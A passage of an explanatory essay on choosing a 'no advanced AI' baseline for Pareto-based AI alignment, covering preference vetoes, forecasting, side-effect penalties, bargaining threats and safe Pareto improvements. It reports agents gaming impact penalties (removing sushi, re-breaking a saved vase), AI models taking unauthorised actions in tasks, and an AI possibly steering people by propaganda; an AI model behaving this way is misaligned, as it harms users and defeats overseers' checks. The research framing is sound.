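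This version depends on how many preferences the rule ignores. People's wish to stay alive is a preference about humans, so the AI has excluded that too. If it hadn't, Intef would veto only if he cared more about the stones than about humanity's survival, including his own. Such people must be extremely rare, but under a universal veto one of them is enough to block a proposal.

### A say over preferences about oneself

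Cederborg doubts that designers could list every dangerous kind of preference, because they can't foresee all the ways billions of people think. He suggests looking instead at whom a preference is about. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* calls his condition Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence (SPADI). An AI design meets it if each person has meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

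Cederborg argues that a superintelligent AI that wanted to hurt Steve could probably get around any restriction, so what the AI wants for Steve matters most to him. Steve can't rely on "the will of humanity" to protect him, because different ways of combining people's wishes produce different group wills, and no separate group mind exists that could object to a bad one. Cederborg compares a group and its members to a person and his cells. Someone who wants to upload his mind to a computer might want all his cells to die afterwards, and this wouldn't show that anybody had misunderstood his wishes.

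Cederborg returns to the example of Dave to show that SPADI conflicts with doing what a group wants. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to remain someone who does. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he no longer enjoys it. They all feel equally strongly, they agree about everything else, and nobody has any general view about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, which the SPADI condition rules out, so adopting SPADI means giving up on an AI that simply carries out the will of a group.

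The Pareto rule would also protect Dave here, because he would be worse off if the AI changed him. But it would also let his enemies veto anything that made his life better. Cederborg recommends treating the rule as trillions of separate demands and giving Steve a say over the demands that concern only him. Steve would still be protected from what the AI might do to him, but other people could no longer stop it from helping him.

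This doesn't settle every conflict. Bob2's demand is about who rules the world, and the temple stones aren't a person. If everyone kept a veto over matters like these, the AI could still be unable to act. Cederborg says SPADI is necessary for safety but far from sufficient, and he doesn't offer a complete replacement for the Pareto rule.

The condition also needs a clearer boundary, and Cederborg admits that it will sometimes be uncertain whether a design meets it. Many preferences concern two people at once. For example, one parent may want to move abroad with a child while the other wants them to stay. A neighbour who hates the sound of cracking knuckles could say that his preference is about what he himself hears.

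In 2004, Yudkowsky considered a more extreme version, an AI that gives each individual their own wish. He thought humanity might eventually choose this, but he opposed starting with it. People could move from a collective design to an individual one but not back, so any mistake in the rules about how individuals affect each other would be permanent. He also worried that an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old baby's own mind might turn the baby into something very strange, since the baby has no wish to become an ordinary adult.

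SPADI requires influence rather than complete control, so parents could still have some say over their children, though somebody would have to decide how much. Yudkowsky's argument for starting with a collective design is also weaker if the resulting AI might want to hurt Steve, who may not survive long enough to benefit from a later design.

### Harsanyi, Dworkin and Sen

John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, thought that society should satisfy people's preferences, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he excluded antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He still counted a hostile person as a member of the moral community and excluded only that person's hostile preferences.

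This is close to Randall's proposal and has the same gap. It depends on people's motives, so it excludes a sadist but not George, who bears nobody malice, or a fanatic who sincerely believes punishment is just.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a broader distinction between personal preferences, which are about what someone gets to enjoy, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. He objected that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. Suppose that 50 people in a town want a theatre for their own use and 40 want a swimming pool. Another 20 never swim but support the pool because they admire athletes. The pool then wins by 60 to 50 because other people like the swimmers.

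Ignoring external preferences would exclude those of George and the sadist, but also those of people who wish others well. A parent's hopes for a child wouldn't count, and neither would the wishes of Arbital's vegans, who want protection for animals and not for themselves. Dworkin doubted that a democracy could separate external preferences from personal ones in practice, and saw individual rights as a way to protect people from the effects of external preferences.

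Applied to the cases above, the three tests give different answers about which preferences still count.

| Preference | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Cederborg's SPADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sadist wants Dave to suffer | ignored | ignored | Dave has a say |
| George wants a specific treatment for heretics | counts | ignored | the heretics have a say |
| A vegan wants better lives for animals | counts | ignored | counts |
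| Bob2 wants no unethical AI in charge | counts | unclear | counts |
| Intef wants the older temple rebuilt | counts | unclear | counts |

Giving people control over their own lives has a cost too, which the economist Amartya Sen identified in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that was notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even better if Prude had to. From best to worst, their rankings are:

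- Prude: nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it
- Lewd: Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it

If each man decides whether to read the book, "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it", because Prude would rather not read it, and "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it", because Lewd would rather read it. But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so each option loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people control over even one personal matter each, if it has to work for every possible set of preferences. He took this as a reason to doubt that we should always follow unanimous preferences, since some of them rest on a wish to meddle.

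With a Pareto baseline, the result depends on who, if anyone, is reading the book at the start. If nobody is reading it, Prude can veto both alternatives, so Lewd never gets to read a book he would enjoy. If Lwed is already reading it, giving it to Prude is a Pareto improvement. Under SPADI, Lewd could read the book even though both men would prefer that Prude read it. They could avoid this by agreeing that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't, but then the AI would have to police what both of them read.

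## Working out what the world without advanced AI would be like

A baseline of "no superintelligence" requires a forecast, because nobody can observe that world once the AI exists. The idle-AI baseline needs a forecast too. The phrase "no advanced AI" could also describe at least five different worlds:

- Everything stays exactly as it is today.
- People keep today's AI systems, but nobody builds better ones.
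- Superintelligence arrives after a delay of, say, twenty years.
- A ban prevents anyone from ever building it.
- One developer decides not to build it, and another goes ahead.

None of these is a world without AI. More than a billion people were using AI by late 2026, so a world with no AI at all is no longer the status quo and would take away something people already have.

### How the five worlds differ

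Freezing the world would give everyone a definite baseline, but an odd one. Nobody would age, so an 80-year-old would have a better baseline than she could expect without the AI. A poor child who was likely to become richer would have a worse one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, let human activity continue instead. Their "baseline value" is how well things would go, judged by the preferences of an AI's designer, if the designer never deployed the AI. In their example, the state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one good spot and one bad spot, and people usually move it towards the good spot. Staying at the starting position has a value of about 4.1, and letting people carry on has a value of about 7.8. An AI that achieved 6 would do better than staying at the starting position but worse than people would have done without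 it.

The difference comes from assuming that people usually make things better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), expects the risk of global catastrophe to rise even without superintelligence, because of other powerful technologies. If he is right, the frozen world might be the better of the two.

A delay affects the young and the old differently. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone if it arrives now and a 2% chance if it arrives in twenty years, and that everyone who survives its arrival gets a very long life. A 20-year-old with a 98% chance of living through the delay has about a 96% chance of getting the long life if the world waits, and 90% if it doesn't. For an 80-year-old with a 10% chance of living that long, the figures are about 10% and 90%. If both care only about these chances, launching now is not a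 Pareto improvement on the delay, because the 20-year-old is worse off. Both could expect to live longer if superintelligence were launched now than if it were permanently banned.

The same ban could lead to several different baselines, depending on how well it works. Bostrom lists many ways even a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or governments might enforce the pause with oppressive surveillance. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended.

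A forecast of what happens if one developer holds back may also have to account for that developer trying again. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world after an AI starts with the world in which it never starts. To make the second world possible, they imagine sending the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. But they admit in a footnote that people would probably just try to turn the AI on again, so a realistic forecast of the world without the AI might contain the same AI a few minutes later.

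Designers could avoid this by stipulating that nobody ever builds superintelligence, as Davidad's baseline seems to do. They would still have to say why nobody builds it, because most people would be better off in a world with an effective treaty than in one where a war had destroyed the chip factories.

### Ageing, disease and other dangers

Ageing and disease lower the baseline for everyone alive today. Bostrom argues that going without superintelligence is not a safe option, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery for someone with severe heart disease who will die without the operation.

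In his simplest model, the average person alive today has 40 years left. Superintelligence either kills everyone immediately, with probability x, or cures ageing. In the second case, people face the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old does now, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching it raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

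For a Pareto improvement, the average isn't enough. The same formula gives different limits for people with more or less time left:

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% |
| 40 | 97% | 33% |
| 70 | 95% | 22% |

Suppose success adds 20 years and the risk is 30%. Launching then raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but lowers it from 70 to 63 for the person with the most to lose, who can veto the launch.

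A worse baseline raises all these limits. If a war or pandemic were about to halve everyone's remaining years, the person with 70 years left would have only 35, and would accept a risk of up to 36% instead of 22%. More plans would become eligible, even though none would be any safer. Medical progress lowers the limits. Bostrom considers a world in which age-related decline becomes 90% slower within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than 10 years does now.

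However, the Pareto rule uses people's preferences, and most people care about more than living as long as possible. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and that an old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake. When he allows for risk aversion and progress in safety research, the best policy in his models is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, calls the support for faster AI development in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom's simplest model implies that someone Häggström's age should accept almost any risk, but under the Pareto rule Häggström could still refuse.

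### Baselines for side-effect penalties

Researchers who train AI agents have faced a smaller version of this problem and had to define their baselines precisely enough to program them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. An agent rewarded for carrying a box across a room might break a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't take the vase into account.

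Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage such side effects by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

total reward = r − β × d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They compared three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began.
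- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

The starting-state baseline can cause interference, in which the agent prevents changes that have nothing to do with it. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi irreversibly moves the world away from the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt before the customer gets it. Agents did this under two of the three ways of measuring d, but not with either inaction baseline, because the customer eats the sushi if the agent does nothing.

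If the Pareto baseline were frozen at today's world, someone who was going to lose a job or an election even without advanced AI would end up below it. The AI would have to prevent or compensate for every such loss.

The inaction baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own good work. In another simulation, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. Some agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt to break. A Pareto baseline doesn't encourage this, because it is only a minimum and carries no penalty for leaving people above it.

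The stepwise baseline removes the reason for offsetting, since the saved vase is already part of the new baseline by the next step. But it also lets the agent ignore dangers it has created. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent driving a car towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the agent has accelerated, doing nothing means hitting the pedestrian. The agent receives a penalty for accelerating, but that penalty is the same whether or not it later brakes, so it has no reason to brake. The original inaction baseline is the world in which the car never set off, so it gives the agent a reason to stop.

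The same thing could happen if an AI compared each new plan with doing nothing from that moment on. Suppose a city has come to depend on the AI for its water. If the AI did nothing, the supply would stop, so almost any terms for continuing it would count as a Pareto improvement. A baseline fixed before the city became dependent would protect the residents better.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) recommend measuring from the beginning for this reason. They also explain that their baseline represents what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good. Its purpose is to separate the effects of the agent's actions from everything else. A Pareto baseline has a broader purpose because it sets how badly off a plan may leave someone, and an outcome that is nobody's fault can still be a poor standard for how an AI should treat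 people.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Even measuring against inaction from the beginning doesn't help if the AI takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that would let an agent close a door it had opened but not let it break a vase it had saved.

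Some later papers change other parts of the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent works and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead counts an action as a harmful side effect if the user didn't authorise it. Across its 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, 15.2% of runs by 11 leading AI models included such an action, and the rate was 38.8% when instructions were ambiguous. This approach avoids having to forecast a world without the AI, but it requires somebody with the authority to give instructions, and an AI acting for all of humanity has billions of users who disagree.

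### Davidad's penalty for departing from the status quo

*A list of core AI safety problems* applies the same idea to superintelligence. Besides the Pareto requirement, Davidad wants a penalty on any plan that makes the world diverge from the status quo, which he defines as a world where "no powerful AI systems take any actions". The penalty should discourage the AI from seeking power or controlling things unrelated to its task.

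Davidad saw that the penalty could backfire. The AI could reduce it by making people behave as it predicts they would in the status quo, much as the agent in the sushi simulation stopped the customer from eating.

His solution is to make the AI very uncertain about human decisions. The AI considers a wide range of possible human behaviour, without assigning a single probability to each possibility, and limits the divergence in the worst case. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether someone will turn left or right. If it forces her to turn left, the worst case is that she would have turned right without it. If it leaves her alone, she can do what she would have done anyway.

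Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked how Davidad's plan would stop an AI from using persuasion to make people "effectively insane". Davidad replied that the AI would argue only about whether a plan met its specification, and that the penalty and the uncertainty would steer it away from plans that used propaganda. Wei Dai then asked how Davidad would define divergence. An AI can't supply clean water without having countless small effects on the future, so the definition has to permit those effects while ruling out propaganda.

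Another commenter gave a partial answer, offering two reasons to expect less propaganda but no definition of divergence. Governments would already have agreed to the plan, so the AI might not need to persuade anyone, and a plan with a short time limit would be less likely to change people's values as a side effect. The commenter accepted that some influence on values was inevitable.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest one possible definition, which describes the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as air pressure in Dhaka and share prices in Shanghai. The AI must keep the probabilities of different results close to what they would be without it, but it could still have small, unpredictable effects. In their example, an AI serves a voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. This changes the voter's mood and leads the voter to choose Alice instead of Bob, and Alice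 wins a very close election. They count this as low impact because nobody could have predicted which way the breakfast would change the result.

But the measurements would have to include the things people care about, and clean water is meant to change some of them. Lindner and colleagues describe a related difficulty in chaotic systems such as the weather, where every action changes a great deal. A strong penalty therefore stops the agent from doing anything, while a weak one may fail to prevent real harm.

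### Better in expectation or better in fact

Bob's supporters are worse off because of the breakfast, although their chances were the same beforehand. Whether this violates a Pareto baseline depends on whether the test uses expected or actual outcomes, which Davidad's procedure left open.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the "harm rate" of an action that is better on average than another as the probability that a given person does worse under it. Suppose that half of all patients survive without a treatment and 60% survive with it. The treatment might save 10% of all patients and harm nobody. Or it might save the 50% who would have died without it and kill another 40% who would have lived. The survival rates are the same in both cases, and no doctor can see what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice.

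A superintelligent AI could probably make much better predictions, but harming even one person in a million would mean 8,000 victims among eight billion people. If it's enough for everyone to be better off in expectation, a plan would be allowed to kill 8,000 people at random, as long as the expected benefits were large enough for everyone to accept the risk in advance.

What a person can expect without advanced AI also depends on whose beliefs the AI uses. Suppose a woman trusts medical progress and expects to live another 60 years without superintelligence, while the AI predicts 40. A plan that gives her 50 makes her better off by the AI's forecast and worse off by her own. If the AI uses her forecast, she can veto the plan even if her optimism is unfounded. If it uses its own, she could lose something she values because the AI thinks she would never have had it.

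People may also have a reason to misreport what they expect. Critch (2017) notes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a bargainer can win concessions by exaggerating how well she would do without an agreement.

### When people's predictions determine their influence

Critch studied two parties who build one machine to act for both of them. They have different goals and different beliefs, and each judges the machine's policy by their own beliefs. He proved that if the policy is Pareto efficient by these beliefs, then at every step the machine must maximise

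w1 × P1 × E1 + w2 × P2 × E2

Here w1 and w2 are the weights the parties start with. P1 is the probability that the first party's beliefs assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, and E1 is the utility that party now expects. P2 and E2 are the corresponding values for the second party. The machine therefore gives more and more weight to the goals of whichever party predicted its observations better.

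In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

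Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red. If we leave out the equal starting weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, so Alice gets the cake. A robot that kept the weights equal would have split it, a policy that both Alice and Bob considered worse beforehand.

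The robot in effect settles a bet between the parties. The shift in weight follows from judging the policy by each party's own beliefs, not from an assumption by Critch that good forecasters deserve more. When the parties share beliefs, their weights stay constant.

If an even split is the Pareto baseline, the bet is a Pareto improvement in expectation, but the loser ends up with 0 instead of 20. If red and green are really equally likely, the bet is worse than the even split for both of them, because each can expect only 0.5 × 30 = 15.

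Repeated bets could leave one party with almost no influence. If Alice and Bob disagreed this strongly about five independent observations and Alice was right every time, her weight would be 9^5 = 59,049 times his. Critch notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee either party an outcome at least as good as their fallback, so that would need a separate rule. He also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If Alice learned that Bob had tested the sensors, she would probably change her mind instead of betting.

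The machine can settle bets only about things it observes. Once the AI exists, nobody can find out whether a prediction about the world without it was right. The woman who expected another 60 years would therefore lose influence only if her optimism also led her to make wrong predictions about the actual world.

### People who exist in only one of the two worlds

Everyone alive when the AI starts has a baseline, including people who would have died soon afterwards, but many people born later have none because they would not have existed without the AI. If a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child, so a plan that changes people's health, work and travel soon changes who exists. Climate policy has the same effect, and this effect is a central subject of the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*.

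Suppose that Clara would be born only without the AI, that Daniel would be born only with it, and that each would have a good life. Daniel can't be worse off than in the baseline, because he doesn't exist in it. Clara has a life in the baseline, but she has none under the plan to compare it with.

One solution is to count only people who are alive now, as Bostrom does in his paper. The AI could then fill the future with miserable people and still pass the Pareto test, unless someone alive today objected. Many parents and grandparents would object, but future people would depend entirely on the concern of people alive today.

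The AI could instead treat not existing as a life worth 0. Preferences don't determine where zero is, so the designers would have to choose. Clara would then count as going from a good life to 0, and no improvement in Daniel's life could make up for her loss. Since any large plan would prevent some happy people like Clara from being born, the AI could hardly do anything.

A third option is to compare positions instead of individuals. For example, the worst-off child born in 2050 under the plan would have to be at least as well off as the worst-off child born in 2050 without it. This would protect future generations without giving Clara a veto. But it would no longer be a Pareto test, because the two children would usually be different people and neither could consent for the other.

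The choice among these options also affects how long the world should wait for superintelligence. Bostrom notes that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction. An 80-year-old alive today would almost certainly die during such a delay.

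## Threats, and boundaries that protect a fallback

A forecast of what happens without an agreement can also be wrong because the people bargaining can change the outcome. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, gives the example of a business negotiation in which one side makes an unacceptable threat. Without the threat, the other side might have just gone home if the talks failed, but now it may call the police. Each side's fallback therefore depends on what happens during the talks, and a party that can worsen the other's fallback may get a better deal.

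### Choosing a threat

Nash's original solution takes the fallback point as given. In 1953, Nash let the parties choose it, in four steps:

1. Each party commits to a threat, meaning whatever it will do if the talks fail.
2. Each party learns the other's threat.
3. Each party demands a certain amount of utility.
4. If both demands are possible together, both parties get what they demanded. Otherwise they carry out their threats.

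The two threats determine the fallback point. Many pairs of demands are stable, because neither party can ask for more without losing the deal. Nash narrowed them down by assuming that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As this uncertainty shrinks, the stable demands converge on the Nash bargaining solution for that fallback. Nash also derived the same solution separately from axioms.

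Suppose Rosa and Tom can divide ten units of utility however they like. If they don't agree and both go home, each has 2. Rosa could damage Tom's home, which would lower her utility by 1 and his by 4. Tom could damage Rosa's home, which would lower his utility by 1 and hers by 2. The table lists Rosa's utility first.

| Rosa's threat | Tom's threat | Fallback point | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | Go home | (2, 2) | (5, 5) |
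| Attack | Go home | (1, −2) | (6.5, 3.5) |
| Go home | Attack | (0, 1) | (4.5, 5.5) |
| Attack | Attack | (−1, −3) | (6, 4) |

Rosa's share is (10 + d1 − d2)/2, where d1 and d2 are her fallback and Tom's, so only the difference between the fallbacks matters. Rosa gains 1.5 by threatening an attack, and Tom gains 0.5 by doing the same, whatever the other does. Both therefore make the threat, and they settle on (6, 4). Neither attacks, but Tom gets 1 less than if they could only go home, because his home is easier to damage.

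In this game, a person gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other person more than the threatener. If people can hurt each other with little enough loss to themselves, the fallback can drop to the worst treatment that each side can impose on the other, which makes it a poor Pareto baseline. Measured from (−1, −3), a deal that gives Rosa all ten units and Tom nothing is a Pareto improvement, although Tom would have had 2 at home.

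The simple formula assumes that Rosa and Tom can transfer utility to each other one for one. In the comments under Critch's post, John Wentworth explained that this requires something like money, in amounts small enough that utility is roughly proportional to it. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the amounts are too large in the cases that matter most, such as superintelligent AIs dividing up the universe. Nash's model doesn't need this assumption. Nash proved that stable threats always exist if the parties may randomise, and that each party does equally well whichever stable threats are used.

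With more people, alliances can make threats too. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* extends the theory to many players by having every group choose a joint threat. When people can transfer utility, the settlement is closely related to the Shapley value, which gives each person the average amount they add when people join a group in random order.

Nash also assumed that the parties have to carry out their threats. Once the talks had failed, Rosa would lose 1 and gain nothing by attacking Tom, so without a binding commitment he could ignore her threat. People often can't bind themselves this way, but AI systems might be able to. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, suggests that an AI could hand a decision to another AI with instructions that outsiders can inspect. It also describes how this could go wrong. Two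 AIs might each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done.

### Somewhere safe to walk away to

Critch concludes that a fallback is only meaningful if something protects it from the negotiation. For many people, that fallback is their home. Norms such as "mind your own business" and "don't threaten to attack people" simplify bargaining because everybody knows what they can go back to. Critch therefore proposes using boundaries to select the fallback point.

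Critch uses "boundary" to mean whatever separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, the firewall around a computer network or a national border. Some boundaries protect information, as when someone doesn't discuss a romantic relationship at work. Unlike a utility function, a boundary is at least partly a physical fact, so it could supply the zero point that preferences lack.

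If both homes are secure, the fallback is for Rosa and Tom to go home, which gives (2, 2), and the deal is (5, 5). If only Rosa's home is secure, she can still threaten Tom but he can't threaten her, so she gets 6.5 instead of 6. Protecting one side can therefore make a deal more unequal. Protection doesn't have to be perfect to work. If a fence meant that Rosa would lose 4 instead of 1 by attacking Tom, she would gain nothing by threatening to attack.

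To find out which fallbacks are secure, Critch asks three questions in order:

1. Does a physical boundary already separate the parties, and is it strong? If so, they can withdraw behind it and use what they have there.
2. If not, does an existing social convention protect the boundary?
3. If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which position they would be in? If so, they may already have agreed "acausally", meaning that each can work out what the others would accept without any communication.

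Critch presents these as research ideas, and they leave several problems unresolved. A boundary protects what is inside it, so someone with a large house and savings has a better fallback than someone who sleeps on the street. Boundaries also don't determine who gets something that lies outside all of them, such as newly discovered oil or the output of a new AI. And the parties may dispute the boundaries themselves. Critch observes that wars are largely about violating existing boundaries and deciding where new ones will be.

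The idea has nevertheless attracted interest as a goal for AI. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes a January 2023 comment in which Davidad's favourite candidate for such a goal was "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". Davidad considered this much less ambitious than giving an AI human values. It would also protect heretics regardless of how much anybody wants to hurt them.

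### Bargaining again after each escalation

Vladimir Nesov, in a comment under Critch's post, suggested that a failed negotiation may lead to another one. The parties first bargain while respecting each other's boundaries. If that fails, they move from trade towards conflict, and bargain again from tighter and less comfortable boundaries. This could continue until they can no longer judge how good or bad the outcomes are.

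For example, suppose two countries are negotiating a trade treaty that would give them ten units to share. If they fail, they will start a trade war, which leaves six units to share in a second negotiation. If that fails too, they will fight a war worth 0 to the first country and −2 to the second. Splitting the gains over war evenly in the second negotiation gives (4, 2). This is the fallback for the first negotiation, where splitting the gains over it evenly gives (6, 4).

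The first country would do 2 units better than the second in the war, and it also gets 2 units more in the peaceful treaty. With even splits, that advantage would stay the same however many stages lay between the treaty and the war. So a rule against starting a war during trade talks doesn't remove the advantage if everyone expects a war to follow later. A secure border would remove it by ending the sequence before the war.

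### An agreement that some people would refuse

Cederborg objects to the idea of an acausal agreement. Gregg and Jeff, whose vetoes ruled out every Pareto improvement on a world without superintelligence, would never have agreed to a convention requiring a powerful AI to leave heretics alone, so nobody's boundaries would have unanimous support.

Whether this is right depends on what the veil of ignorance hides. In the philosopher John Rawls's version, people don't know their own moral convictions. Gregg would then have to consider that he was far more likely to be a heretic than a fanatic, so he would probably agree to protect everyone. If he kept his convictions, he might still refuse, because he would think he deserved punishment if he turned out to be a heretic. Rawls's veil secures his agreement only by hiding what he cares about most, so the real Gregg could reasonably deny that he ever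 agreed.

The other two tests don't need everyone's agreement. A locked door keeps Gregg out whether or not he approves, and conventions against assault survive even though some people reject them. But a superintelligent AI could probably break through any physical barrier, and conventions work partly because people can punish those who break them. The AI's designers could still instruct it to respect boundaries, but they would be imposing a rule that Gregg hadn't agreed to.

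### Improving on whatever the delegates would do

Another approach is to leave the fallback unknown and look for changes that help everyone whatever it turns out to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021).

In one example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country's parliament appoints a delegate to decide whether to demand the desert. By default, both delegates send armies, because a country without an army risks invasion. If both demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments trust their delegates but can't predict what they will do.

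Each parliament could instead give its delegate a new instruction that applies only if the other country gives the same one. The delegate must leave the army at home and treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. A contract could pay the delegates accordingly. The table lists Aliceland's utility first.

| Demands | Default, with armies | New instruction | Delegates' view of the new outcome |
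|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | (−3, −3) | (1, 1) | (−3, −3) |
| Only Aliceland demands | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Only Bobbesia demands | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Neither demands | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The delegates face the same decision as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, both countries are now 4 units better off. Otherwise, nothing changes. The Pareto baseline is whatever the delegates would have done by default, which nobody has to know.

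The two countries might be unable to agree on an ordinary peace treaty worth (1, 1). If each expects the other to back down, each expects to get 2 and refuses. But both can accept the new instruction, because it is at least as good for them whichever forecast is right. They also don't have to agree on a fair division of the desert.

The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and in the zero and unit of each player's utility. The delegates must also treat the harmless clash as a disaster. If they used the countries' true utilities under the new instruction, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did. Both would then demand it, and the result would always be (1, 1), which is worse for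 Aliceland if Bobbesia would otherwise have backed down.

Changing a delegate's goals may be impossible, or hard for the other side to verify. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore studies commitments that people can check afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players make written choices that an agreed table converts into real actions and payments. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Every original utility v becomes 0.5v + 2.5:

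| Written choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Only the first dares | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Only the second dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

Because the players' own goals stay the same, daring must still carry a risk of a crash. The agreement produces the outcome worth −2 by a lottery between a crash and both swerving. With these numbers, the chance of a crash is 5/12. In experiments on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

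*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the reasoning to someone who chooses rules for others. An AI's designer could sometimes show that one procedure is better for everyone than another without predicting the result of either.

### Giving threats a harmless target

The same method can make threats less damaging. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what he cares about. For example, the agent could care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead,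 with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

If the agent cares equally about both threats, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal. Alice also has to believe that the agent has this goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. Describing the goal in a prompt worked much less well than further training or a procedure with three separate prompts. In that procedure, the model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Separating these steps matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in.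 The three-prompt procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

Surrogate goals can deflect threats made only to win concessions. A fanatic who wants to torture heretics for its own sake would gain nothing from burning money, so he would have no reason to switch to that harmless threat.

### Which improvement, and would anyone join?

There may be several safe Pareto improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine another instruction under which Aliceland peacefully gets the desert whenever both countries demand it. Aliceland prefers this version and Bobbesia prefers the original, so they have a new bargaining problem. A country could avoid this problem by accepting whichever version the other demands, since both versions prevent war.

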